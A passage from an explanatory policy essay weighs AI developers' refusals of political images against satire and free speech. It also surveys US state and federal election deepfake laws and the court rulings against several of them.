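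Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. They warn against assuming that closed models are safe. This warning matters a lot for political images, because some hosted services, such as Grok, refuse very little. An open image model therefore adds less risk than it would if every hosted service followed OpenAI's rules.

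### Blocked satire and commentary

Refusals also stop people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. In 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined all his requests for a real debate. Hashmi had not agreed to this use of her likeness, and viewers might have mistaken the AI's answers for her positions. But a ban on depicting candidates without consent would have blocked a stunt that drew attention to her refusal to debate, which is a legitimate subject for a campaign.

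Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire as "Mr Reagan", used AI to narrate a mock Kamala Harris campaign video in her voice. In it, she calls herself the "ultimate diversity hire". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case summary by his lawyers, says he labelled the video as parody. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal".

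OpenAI turns some images into cartoons, a compromise that it says "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary". This works for jokes that a drawing can convey, but a spoof of a campaign ad loses more, because much of its humour comes from how closely it resembles a real ad.

Displacement also limits how much satire is lost to refusals. A professional satirist with a large audience can use another tool or hire an impressionist, so refusals mostly prevent satire by casual users. The deception they prevent may also come mostly from casual users. Critics can't consistently argue both that refusals are useless because everyone switches tools and that they silence a great deal of satire, but they can argue that casual users make far more jokes than deceptions.

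Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service refuses 1,000 casual users and 800 of them give up. If one in 20 of those wanted to deceive voters, the refusals prevent 40 deceptions but also block 760 harmless pictures. That may still be worthwhile if the 40 are fake notices that polling stations have closed, but probably not if they are unflattering pictures of a senator that few people would believe. This favours narrow rules on voting and on invented statements over a ban on all images of politicians.

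### Private companies as judges of political speech

Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what is acceptable. They consider open models better in this respect because other people can make different choices. A government that restricted the images a developer refuses to make would have to defend its rule in court. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts the US government but not private companies, so a user whom OpenAI refuses has no comparable right to make it justify its decision. Stability AI also did not have to justify the blocking it suddenly introduced before the 2024 election.

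Defenders reply that a refusal is not a ban, because the user can still publish the message. They add that a law forcing a company to make pictures of candidates would restrict the company's own freedom, and that companies have different rules, so no single one decides what political images people can make.

This defence weakens as companies adopt the same rules, although refusals prevent the most harm when those rules are widely shared. Open models ease the problem by letting satirists and dissenters avoid the companies' restrictions, but forgers can use them too. A reasonable compromise is for companies to agree on a few clear prohibitions, such as a ban on false voting information, and set their own policies on more disputed uses. Publishing error rates and allowing appeals would address some of the remaining complaints.

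Companies may also relax their rules to please politicians. Harper told Route Fifty that companies currently have little political reason to step in. He also noted that the White House and President Trump had posted AI videos denigrating protesters and political opponents. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has a reason to avoid rules that would cover such videos.

### Whether restrictions favour incumbents

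Incumbents usually have more staff and get more news coverage than challengers, so a ban on using AI for mass emails could hurt a challenger more. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns use slightly more AI than incumbents' do, but they did not measure whether any developer's rule affected a race. OpenAI also allows campaigns to use its tools for translation, planning and everyday writing, which saves time for a small staff without breaking the rule on mass messaging.

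Restrictions on deepfakes could help challengers, because voters know less about newcomers, who may also find it harder to get a correction into the news. But likeness checks and opt-outs work best for famous politicians, who can often rebut a fake most easily. Developers could reduce this imbalance by adding official candidate lists to their filters, though names alone would not identify a candidate in an uploaded photograph.

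### State deepfake laws in court

Laws against distributing deceptive fakes apply whichever model the maker used, so switching to an open model doesn't avoid them. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that most of these laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. They found no overall association between the laws and how much AI content candidates publish. Courts have also blocked several of them.

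California passed two laws on deceptive election media in September 2024. AB 2839 was aimed at people who distribute it, and AB 2655 at large platforms. Kohls sued within minutes of the governor signing them, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X later joined the litigation.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the federal district court for eastern California struck down AB 2839. The law covered digitally altered media that a reasonable person would take as authentic and that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

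California won on the first part. The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the New Hampshire robocall. The state also argued that its law resembled established rules against fraud and defamation, covered only content that looked authentic, and exempted parody with a disclaimer. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California, but the judge noted that EPIC conceded AB 2839 was broader than existing laws on impersonation and the use of a person's likeness.

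The state lost on the second part for several reasons. The law covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It let anyone who received the content sue, whereas defamation law requires a plaintiff who was actually harmed. It also required only that harm be reasonably likely, not that it be proven. The judge suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or one that let only injured candidates sue. He also found AB 2839 too vague. According to Kohls's lawyers, the state could not say whether his Harris video violated it.

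The judge also thought fact-checks could help correct deepfakes. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, where X users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. California's expert replied that deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for the government to counter. The experiments give California some support, since even a specific warning left about half of a deepfake's influence in place. Most chatbots also failed to identify the Brennan Center's fake images. But the state had to prove that milder measures would fail, and the judge found that it had not seriously explored them.

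AB 2655 failed on different grounds. The court ruled in August 2025 that Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms, overrode it. The law required platforms with at least a million users in California to let people report deceptive election media, reply within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the law's definition. California appealed, arguing that the law doesn't punish platforms for editorial decisions because it leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that a platform must still judge whether each reported post fits the definition. X has a point, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a clip would fool a reasonable viewer. FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) also asks the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

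On 30 January 2026, a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over a law that was too broad.

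Even a disclosure rule can be blocked in court. Montana's AI ad law required disclaimers on negative ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A judge stopped the state from enforcing it against former Republican legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee that planned to use AI in ads for the 2026 general election. The order covers only them, Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

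Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived so far without a court finding it constitutional. An appeals court refused to suspend it because the politician challenging it had waited 16 months to ask (Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026)). In a separate case, a judge found that X could not bring its Section 230 claim because X had not shown it was likely to break the law (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X has since amended its challenge, which the state has asked the court to dismiss (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

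States could also regulate the companies that make the tools. Section 230 covers users' content, so it is a weaker defence for a company whose own model produced the image. Minnesota already has such a law for nude images of real people. In September 2026 a judge allowed the state to enforce it while a lawsuit by xAI continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). A similar law for images of candidates would be harder to defend because it would restrict political speech. Such a law also could not remove open models from people's computers.

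### Federal proposals, platform labels and broadcasters

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that OpenAI supports, would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity. Congress, unlike a state, could change Section 230 if it conflicted with the ban, but the First Amendment would still apply. The "knowingly" requirement protects people who share a fake by mistake but doesn't by itself protect satirists, who know their videos are synthetic. Whether the ban covered satire would depend largely on how courts interpreted "deceptive".

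Gueorguieva and colleagues describe an October 2026 House proposal that would only require a label on altered or simulated video or audio of a candidate, either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a small "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign. The symbol would interfere less with a parody than California's disclaimer, which Kohls's lawyers say was too large to fit on his videos. It might therefore survive a legal challenge more easily, but it would also be easier to miss, like the faint label on the Talarico video.

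Platforms can label content whether it came from a hosted model, an open one or ordinary editing software. They can see how widely posts are spreading and concentrate on the few that reach many people. But they have to identify a fake before they can label it. In Slovakia, where the recording appeared two days before the vote, a label added after 36 hours would have come too late for much of the audience. Labels are less restrictive than refusals because they leave satire available, but a mistaken label on a genuine recording helps a politician who wants to deny it.

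Broadcasters know who is paying for an ad, which makes a disclosure rule easier to enforce on television than on anonymous accounts. Federal law forbids stations from censoring candidates' own ads, but they can reject ads from outside groups. California's AB 2839 let broadcasters air deceptive content with a disclaimer and exempted them from damages, but the judge counted this lighter treatment against the law because it discriminated between speakers.

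Campaigns and outside groups have the money and staff to get around a developer's refusal. Rules for paid ads would cover them, but not free posts or covert operators.
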